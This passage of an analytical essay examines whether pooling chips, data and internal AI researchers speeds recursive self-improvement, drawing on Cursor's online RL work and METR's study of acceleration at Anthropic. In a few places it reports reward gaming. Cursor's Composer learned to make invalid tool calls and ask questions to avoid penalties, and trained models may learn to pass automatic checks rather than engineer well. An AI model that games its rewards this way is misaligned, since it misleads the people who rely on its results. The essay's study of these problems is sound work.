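Their data can't show which of the two is right. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. They also set research compute at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research as on final training that year. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio changed, the estimate of −0.10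 could be badly wrong, because their assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant and so all of the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Much of the disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result of a full-sized run, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. AI systems that were better than human researchers at designing and interpreting small tests could ease the computing bottleneck without any new chips.

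More efficient training methods could ease it too. If a discovery doubles algorithmic efficiency, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. But if the company uses the discovery to build a more capable model, and then has to experiment on models of that capability, it can run no more experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu assume this less favourable case in their count of large experiments.

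Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AI systems, each better than the best human AI researcher, worked on it. They argue that existing data and assumptions are too unreliable to settle the debate, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

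Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR test in which computing power does not seem to have been the main bottleneck. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Their first improvements were cheap, but progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, including the cost of chips for experiments. Human contributors could still make training faster, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, but they suggest that a company whose AI agents run out of ideas would gain little from pooling chips until it had better AI.

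### Gains that depend on scale

Besides helping a company make discoveries, extra chips might increase the benefit of each one. Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. The largest combination of improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas an earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

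Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to changes that matter more in larger runs. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also learned to divide their computing power better between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress over the whole period raised efficiency by a factor of about 20 for a training run of 10^16 calculations, and by a factor of 3,360 for a run of about 10^22, typical of leading models in 2023. They conclude that companies with the most computing power have gained more from better algorithms than smaller companies have.

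This would favour a company that pooled its chips to train larger models, but doubling the size of a run would not add very much. The efficiency gain rose from 20 to 3,360 over about 20 doublings of the training run, an average increase of about 30 percent per doubling. This is in addition to the usual benefit of a larger run.

The estimates call for caution. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. The study also leaves out later advances such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The size of the gain also depends on which older design is used for comparison. A newer Transformer design called mixture-of-experts has an advantage over LSTMs that appears to grow by about 63 percent a year as training runs get larger, but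 it is about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every training size. Leading companies already use Transformers, so a large company can expect a further advantage only if the next major discovery also works better at scale.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps mainly in large runs can look unremarkable in a small test. A company might therefore need large experiments to find such a method. This makes small experiments a less reliable substitute for large ones and strengthens the case that compute for experiments is a bottleneck.

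Cunningham and colleagues accepted these findings in a September 2026 reply, and used an extreme example to show what the findings could mean for RSI. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A company with brilliant AI researchers could end up with algorithms that it doesn't have the chips to exploit. If it then doubled its training compute to 20, capability would rise from 100 to 400.

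They also offer a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Scale would then be less of an advantage than the historical data suggest. Companies also don't always choose the largest run they could do. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although it had previously used about 100 times as much for each numbered generation as for the one before.

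### What a company can pool in practice

Two companies that pool their chips do not automatically get one large cluster. In a final training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which is easiest if they are of the same type and in the same place. Anthropic alone uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and engineers have to adapt software to each kind. Experiments and the work of AI systems that do research are easier to divide into separate jobs. A mixed collection of chips in distant data centres could therefore relieve a shortage of computing power for small experiments, even if it were little use for one large training run. It would help less with experiments that are close to full size.

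Customers also use much of the capacity. If Anthropic had stopped serving all of its customers in the first half of 2026, it would have had at most about 50 percent more computing power for everything else and lost $16.3 billion in revenue. A merger partner's chips may not be available either, since some companies rent their data centres to rivals under long contracts.

The advantage of pooling over buying chips is that the chips already exist. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, yet it says it has consistently had less computing power than its customers wanted. AI companies have to book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much of it customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*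 (2026). A company that merged with the owner of idle or badly used chips could put them to work much sooner.

The time this would save depends on how fast the supply of computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a company's capacity were growing at that rate, a merger that doubled its chips would put it about seven months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its capacity would stay twice as large as it would have been without the merger, but the company would still need new chips every year to keep up with its growing AI labour.

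Those chips and the specialised memory inside them would have to come from outside suppliers, some of which are also competitors. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with Nvidia chips for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, roughly twice Anthropic's average monthly computing bill in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

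Electricity is even harder to pool, because a data centre needs a connection to its local grid. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Local opposition can also stop a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

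## What pooling data adds

Data is less flexible than chips, which can run whatever job a company gives them. Models learn different things from different kinds of data, and a company that already has plenty of one kind gains little from more of it. A merger partner's data speeds up recursive self-improvement only if it makes AI better at AI research.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate two kinds of AI capability. *Narrow capabilities*, such as writing and testing training code, help improve algorithms. *Broad capabilities*, such as managing a sales team, matter to the wider economy. In their model, better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency therefore does not include broad capabilities.

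Suppose a company acquires records that make its model 20 percent better at predicting what shoppers will buy, but no better at programming or designing experiments. Its products may improve, but its research goes no faster. Data that made the model 2 percent better at designing experiments would do more to speed up recursive self-improvement.

A company's algorithms could improve faster and faster while its AI made slow progress at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks, whereas other practical skills may require data the company lacks.

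They call the clean division a strong simplification. Progress on tasks with easily checked answers, such as maths and coding, could eventually spill over into other work. Broad capabilities can also help research indirectly by bringing in revenue to buy chips.

### What each kind of data teaches

| Kind of data | What a model can learn from it | Bearing on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Public text and social posts | Language, facts, opinions and current events | Some, because it includes papers and tutorials on AI, but rivals have most of it too |
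| Records of consumer behaviour | What people buy, watch and click on | Almost none |
| Sensor and satellite data | How the physical world looks and changes | Little for software, possibly more for robots and factories |
| Code and sessions with coding agents | How to write, test and repair software | Direct, because researchers run their experiments in code |
| The company's own research records | Which experiments to run and which ideas have failed | The most direct |

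Public text has been essential to AI's research skills. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and codebases, not just from the original paper. But a social network's archive gives its owner an advantage only if models can learn something useful from it that they can't learn from the rest of the web.

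*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that pooling data would speed up self-improvement. It compares two open models with almost the same architecture and training setup, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Qwen3 performs far better, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its training data. Qwen3's dataset is larger and much closer to the tasks developers want models to do, while Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. Millidge writes from experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements. If he is right, though, adding millions of ordinary conversations to a model's training data would be a poor way to improve its ability to do research.

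SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the same owner as the social network X. At the July 2026 launch of its model Grok 4.5, the company described the training data as coding, science, engineering and maths, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes the company on its "domain-focused selection" of data. Neither description gives the amount of text that came from X. The investment research firm Sacra argues in *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset* that social posts cannot teach a model to repair a failing test the way programmers' accepted edits can.

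Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains that code is such good training material because a program's text is the program itself, whereas most text about other work only describes it. Reed compares learning from such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write convincing advice about a board game and still play it badly.

Sessions with coding agents include failed attempts, tool use and the user's corrections, which finished code lacks. Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX bought in August 2026, contributed trillions of tokens (fragments of text) of this data to Grok 4.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

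Even so, most programmers are not doing AI research. Their sessions can teach a model to implement an experiment but rarely show how to choose one. Forethought notes that coding data is abundant, while data showing good research taste is much scarcer. An AI company could collect more by recording its researchers' screens. Its records of failed experiments are also valuable, because published papers mostly report what worked. A merger with another AI company would add more of these records, which a social network or a retailer would not have, and might save each company from repeating the other's failures.

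### The case for a data bottleneck

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article by Reed on the news site Transformer, argues that a lack of data will slow self-improvement. AI research involves many skills that people learn from experience, such as running huge computing clusters or coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet, so models would lack examples of it even if they learned more from each example they had.

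Companies could create the missing data, but Reed expects this to take months or years. He thinks that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first attempt would fail and researchers would need more time to learn how to use the recordings.

Human expertise is also a bottleneck for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model practises in environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading AI companies, told Transformer that some environments require top security experts, who are very scarce. He warned that companies that try to scale up too fast will "just produce slop".

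One reply is that AI can generate its own training data. A model can produce many maths problems with solutions, and a program can check the solutions and keep only the correct ones. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the selected solutions can be better than the model's usual work. Software tests can check code in the same way, so synthetic data works best in areas close to the narrow capabilities.

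Automatic checks can still reward the wrong thing. Reed cites evidence from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model trained on these grades may improve more at passing the checks than at engineering. The problem would be worse for research taste, since the value of an experiment may take months to become clear.

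AI can also help build the environments. For Grok 4.5, Cursor had engineers specify a problem and a way to verify solutions, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. The company says some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This is a small self-improvement loop, because the previous model helped make the next model's training data. It eases the shortage McIntyre describes, although people still had to decide what counted as a solution.

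### Whether better methods make data go further

Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the need for data. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Part of their analysis concerns *effective data*, a measure in which learning twice as much from the same text counts as having twice the text. Suppose a company has 10 trillion tokens and its data efficiency doubles every year. After three years, it can learn as much from those tokens as it once would have from 80 trillion.

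Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for the view that most algorithmic progress is of this kind, which would mean that data need not become a bottleneck. Earlier evidence from image recognition points the other way. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a 2022 study, found that innovations that save computing power explained between four and eleven times as much of the variation in performance as innovations that save data. (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) covers older image models, so it does not directly contradict the findings on language.)

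Millidge's argument is a bigger challenge to this reply. If companies improved their models mostly by making better data, some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress came from data work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold progress each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. The article attributes the gain partly to better data and partly to methods that work best in large training runs, but finds that neither explanation fully accounts for the numbers.

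Forecasts of RSI depend partly on whether past progress came from clever algorithms or expensive new data. Automated researchers could continue algorithmic progress with the data they already have, but if progress came from new data, they would have to keep producing better data too. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20 percent of their computing power to generate data. To settle the question, Millidge proposes training both a 2022 design and a 2025 design on each year's data, with the same computing power, to see whether changing the design or the data helps more.

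Forethought accepts that data will cause delays. Today, companies can improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which is harder. AI may also invent methods that have no tutorials or codebases, and so be worse at using them than at using today's methods.

But a delay need not stop acceleration. Suppose successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop, and data problems make each take 50 percent longer. They would then take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought expects data problems to at most double the length of an intelligence explosion. This reasoning assumes that data problems slow each generation by about the same proportion. If they instead multiplied the three development times by 1.5, 2 and 3, the generations would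 take 18, 18 and about 20 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

Forethought is less confident about the period before AI can do AI research. Data shortages might significantly delay reaching that point, especially if skills learned in one environment do not carry over to others. Pooling relevant data could therefore do more to automate AI research sooner than to affect whether progress later sustains itself.

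The disagreement is wider over broad capabilities. Reed argues that AI cannot learn to close business deals or run large companies inside a data centre, because the information it needs comes from how real people respond. Forethought answers that a good learning algorithm can transfer to new fields even when a trained model cannot. AlphaZero, for example, used the same algorithm to learn chess and Go. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. If Reed is right, a conglomerate with real factories and customers would have an advantage in broad capabilities, even if its data did little for AI research.

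### How use of a product becomes training signal

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains models on user behaviour. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes the process:

1. The model examines the code and either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
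2. The software records whether the programmer accepts the suggestion.
3. Cursor converts the response into a reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and no suggestion earns 0.
4. Training adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
5. Cursor gives the new version to users and collects fresh responses, because responses to the old version are a poor guide to improving the new one.

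The model gets a reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion and −0.25 when the programmer doesn't, so a suggestion with acceptance chance p has an average reward of p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the suggestion feature handled more than 400 million requests a day.

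The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes a coding tool more pleasant to use but adds little to what the model can do for research.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle used billions of tokens from user interactions and took about five hours, including tests to check that the new version was no worse. In a test with real users, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 percent faster.

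User feedback can also teach bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems by changing the reward. They showed that product use can improve a coding model within hours, but did not test whether the model became better at AI research.

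### More users, more data

Some people argue that this process gives the largest company a lasting advantage, because more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. As in the research loop, the elasticities of the steps multiply. Suppose a model that is 1 percent better attracts 3 percent more use, each 1 percent of extra use brings 1 percent more data, and 1 percent more data makes the model 0.05 percent better. The product is 0.15, far below the 1 needed for runaway growth, so an initial 1 percent improvement eventually grows to about 1.18 percent.

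The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has published good estimates. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers still need to measure how strongly data affects capability, and they found very few estimates of how much AI companies spend on data.

Extra users bring diminishing returns. Suppose each training step requires 10 million responses. A tool with 40 million requests a day would collect them in six hours, one with 400 million in 36 minutes, and one with 4 billion in less than four minutes. The company would still have to train, test and release the new version. Feedback also becomes scarcer as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond only every few hours or less often, though each response will judge a complete result. And if most users ask for similar things, a company can have billions of sessions that contain almost nothing about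 designing AI experiments.

A company may not be allowed to train on the data it holds. Businesses often refuse permission because their data sets them apart from competitors, and Forethought describes "we will never train on your data" as the winning pitch for selling AI to these businesses. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes, and a merger does not remove those restrictions.

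A merger can give a company more data while making customers less willing to supply it. Many developers had valued Cursor's zero-data-retention arrangements, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). In August, Cursor turned on a code-hosting service by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry at about the same time. A company can also lose suppliers through a merger. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms.

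Forethought expects many businesses to share their data eventually, either for a very high price or under exclusive agreements. An exclusive agreement could let an AI company train a model that only the customer may use. The customer's knowledge would then stay out of the AI company's other models, so the company would not get the pooled data from many customers on which the feedback argument depends.

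Rivals can also find substitutes for pooled data. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's method, which treats a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. Any company with users can copy the technique. Companies with too few users can pay experts for demonstrations. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each. These companies with too few users can also train on a stronger model's outputs if its owner's terms allow it.

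Cursor itself relied on substitutes to build Composer 2.5. It started with Kimi 2.5, a model anyone can download, then trained it further on a large collection of code and with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's tool, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

Before the merger, Cursor had plenty of coding data but not enough chips, and SpaceX had the opposite problem. When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said that computing power had been the bottleneck in training its models. According to SpaceXAI, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), their first joint model, Grok 4.5, outperformed some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not those two companies' largest and latest ones. Because Grok 4.5 had both more computing power and new data, it is impossible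 to tell from its results how much the data contributed. Cursor also acknowledges that the model had an unfair advantage on Cursor's own benchmark, because the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code.

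## What AI researchers inside the company add, and how far this has been measured

Unlike chips and data, AI models that do research are something the company makes itself, and it can use a new one in its own work before anyone else has access to it. Outsiders could do little more than guess how much this speeds up a company's progress until November 2026, when METR published a study using Anthropic's internal data.

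### How an internal model helps with research

Imagine a researcher who suspects that removing near-duplicate exercises from a training set would make a model better at maths. An *internal model*, which the company uses but has not released, can help with every part of the project:

- Writing code: it writes the program that finds the duplicates and adapts the training software to the new dataset.
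- Running experiments: it starts small training runs with and without the duplicates, watches for failures and restarts jobs that crash.
- Proposing ideas: if the gain is disappointing, it suggests what to try next, such as removing only the easiest duplicates.
- Checking results: it looks for mistakes, such as test questions that slipped into the training set, and repeats the runs to see whether the gain was luck.

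AI has taken over more of the coding than of other research work. Anthropic traces the change to 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste. In 2026, models began to work alone for longer, and engineers moved towards directing and reviewing what Claude writes.

Progress has been less even in the other parts, because they are harder to check. A program that finds duplicates either works or doesn't, but a proposal for a new training method may look sensible for months before it fails. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts especially rapid gains on large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. These gains were one reason its author raised their estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research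 by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent.

### The head start from unreleased models

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's study calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic's researchers could use each one while customers and competitors could use only older models.

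The value of this head start depends on how much better the internal model is than the best one a rival can use. For example, the internal model might make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, while the best model available to a rival makes it 1.6 times as fast. In the four months before release, the company would make as much progress as it would in eight months without AI, and the rival would make 6.4 months' worth. If the company always had a newer model in its laboratories than on the market, it would keep gaining ground on rivals, except those with equally good internal models.

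An internal model also needs chips to run on. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as the public does. This number is rough, but the need for chips matters for pooling, because a company with an excellent model and few spare chips could give it to only some of its researchers, or would have to limit how long the model can work on each problem.

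Unreleased models also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether progress is speeding up. Zvi notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the released models' scores. A single jump would put Anthropic ahead by a fixed amount, whereas a faster pace would keep adding to its progress. The newer internal models' scores fit a faster pace better. Including unreleased models also raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times the earlier rate, in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies the model), to 1.9 times in METR's estimate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

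### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

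METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

METR also considered the interviews, surveys and internal records in its overall judgement. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though some disagree.

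The size of the acceleration surprised many people who follow the subject. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Because ideas get harder to find, a company whose training runs do not grow faster would need a very large increase in its other inputs to double its pace of progress.

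That appears to be what happened at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's other sources of progress must therefore have sped up by more than overall progress did. For example, suppose larger training runs used to account for half of the yearly rise in the index and still add the same amount. The other half must then have become 2.8 times as large to make the total 1.9 times as large (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9).

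METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. In the simplest interpretation, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, other changes alone would have raised it to 1.2, and AI added the remaining 0.8. METR calls the 80 percent substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Researchers also had some AI help in the earlier period, since Claude was already running code for engineers in 2025. The estimate therefore compares heavy use of AI with lighter use, and may understate AI's total contribution to Anthropic's research.

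Most of this contribution comes from AI that assists people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic has therefore not achieved recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, even if AI has nearly doubled the company's pace. This kind of progress could also occur with a feedback loop too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6.

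METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experimental compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information. The finding also does not show whether pooling resources would help. A chip shortage could slow Anthropic without stopping it, and a merger that brought in more chips would then speed up its research.

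### Reasons to doubt the estimate

AECI relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has been improving fastest on these tasks. Anthropic could double its pace of improvement on them while its models improved much more slowly at judging which research directions are promising. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already answer most of the questions correctly and have little room to improve.

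The 1.9 figure is the ratio of Anthropic's later rate of progress to its earlier one, so an unusually slow earlier rate would inflate it. METR notes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, the index rose by 10 points a year at first and by 19 points a year later. If Anthropic's normal rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration was only about 1.5.

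When METR includes other companies' models, the acceleration it measures falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from how its older models were scored.

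New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI researchers. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability with their trends since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which seemed to be caused by the arrival of reasoning models. A method that spreads through the industry like this could speed up progress at several companies at once, and anyone studying one company could mistake part of that speedup for the effect of the company's internal models.

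The true acceleration could also be larger than METR thinks. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. If Anthropic automates more of its research, its pace could increase again. An average since October 2025 would be slow to show such a change, because it weights the early months as heavily as the latest ones.

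### What Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future models. In a few cases, Anthropic had not given METR the information either. Anthropic also dropped one planned check before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check concerned how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

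Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

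His defence implies that knowing how to use AI in research is an asset in itself. A rival with similar chips and a similar model might still be slower if it had not learned how to organise the research. Pooling could spread this knowledge to a merger partner, but researchers who change jobs could also spread it.

Outside the company, Salvaggio considers the missing evidence a reason for doubt, while Zvi infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. Zvi may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Publishing that evidence might therefore have weakened public confidence in the estimate as easily as strengthened it.

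Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, criticises what Anthropic told the public before the study. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

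The public statement was compatible with 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety commitments. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

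### The companies' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published other measures of how far they have automated their research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

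Claude's share of the work is a poor guide to how much it speeds the work up. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish all the work in 74 percent of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as the people it replaced, its share would still be 26 percent, but the work would go no faster. The speedup could also be much greater than 1.35 times, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

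Zvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly close to complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already does. METR's interviews give some reason to doubt that, since the most important parts of model training are among the tasks AI cannot yet do alone.

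OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This is a claim about what the system can do, and a system that completes every task could still add little to a project if most of the difficulty lay in choosing the tasks.

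OpenAI's other figure is that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months. This measures an input to research. The company could have used those chips for experiments, so it presumably expects the agents to be worth the compute. But a company that gives its agents a hundred times as much computing power might get twice as much research, or ten times as much, and this figure would be the same in both cases.

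### Why a faster researcher is not an equally faster company

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one employee does not translate directly into a gain for the company.

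METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse answer options, and question framing that made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. A controlled trial comparing the same kind of work with and without AI would be more reliable, but such trials have become hard to run. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers now depend on AI so much that they refuse to join a group that has to work without it.

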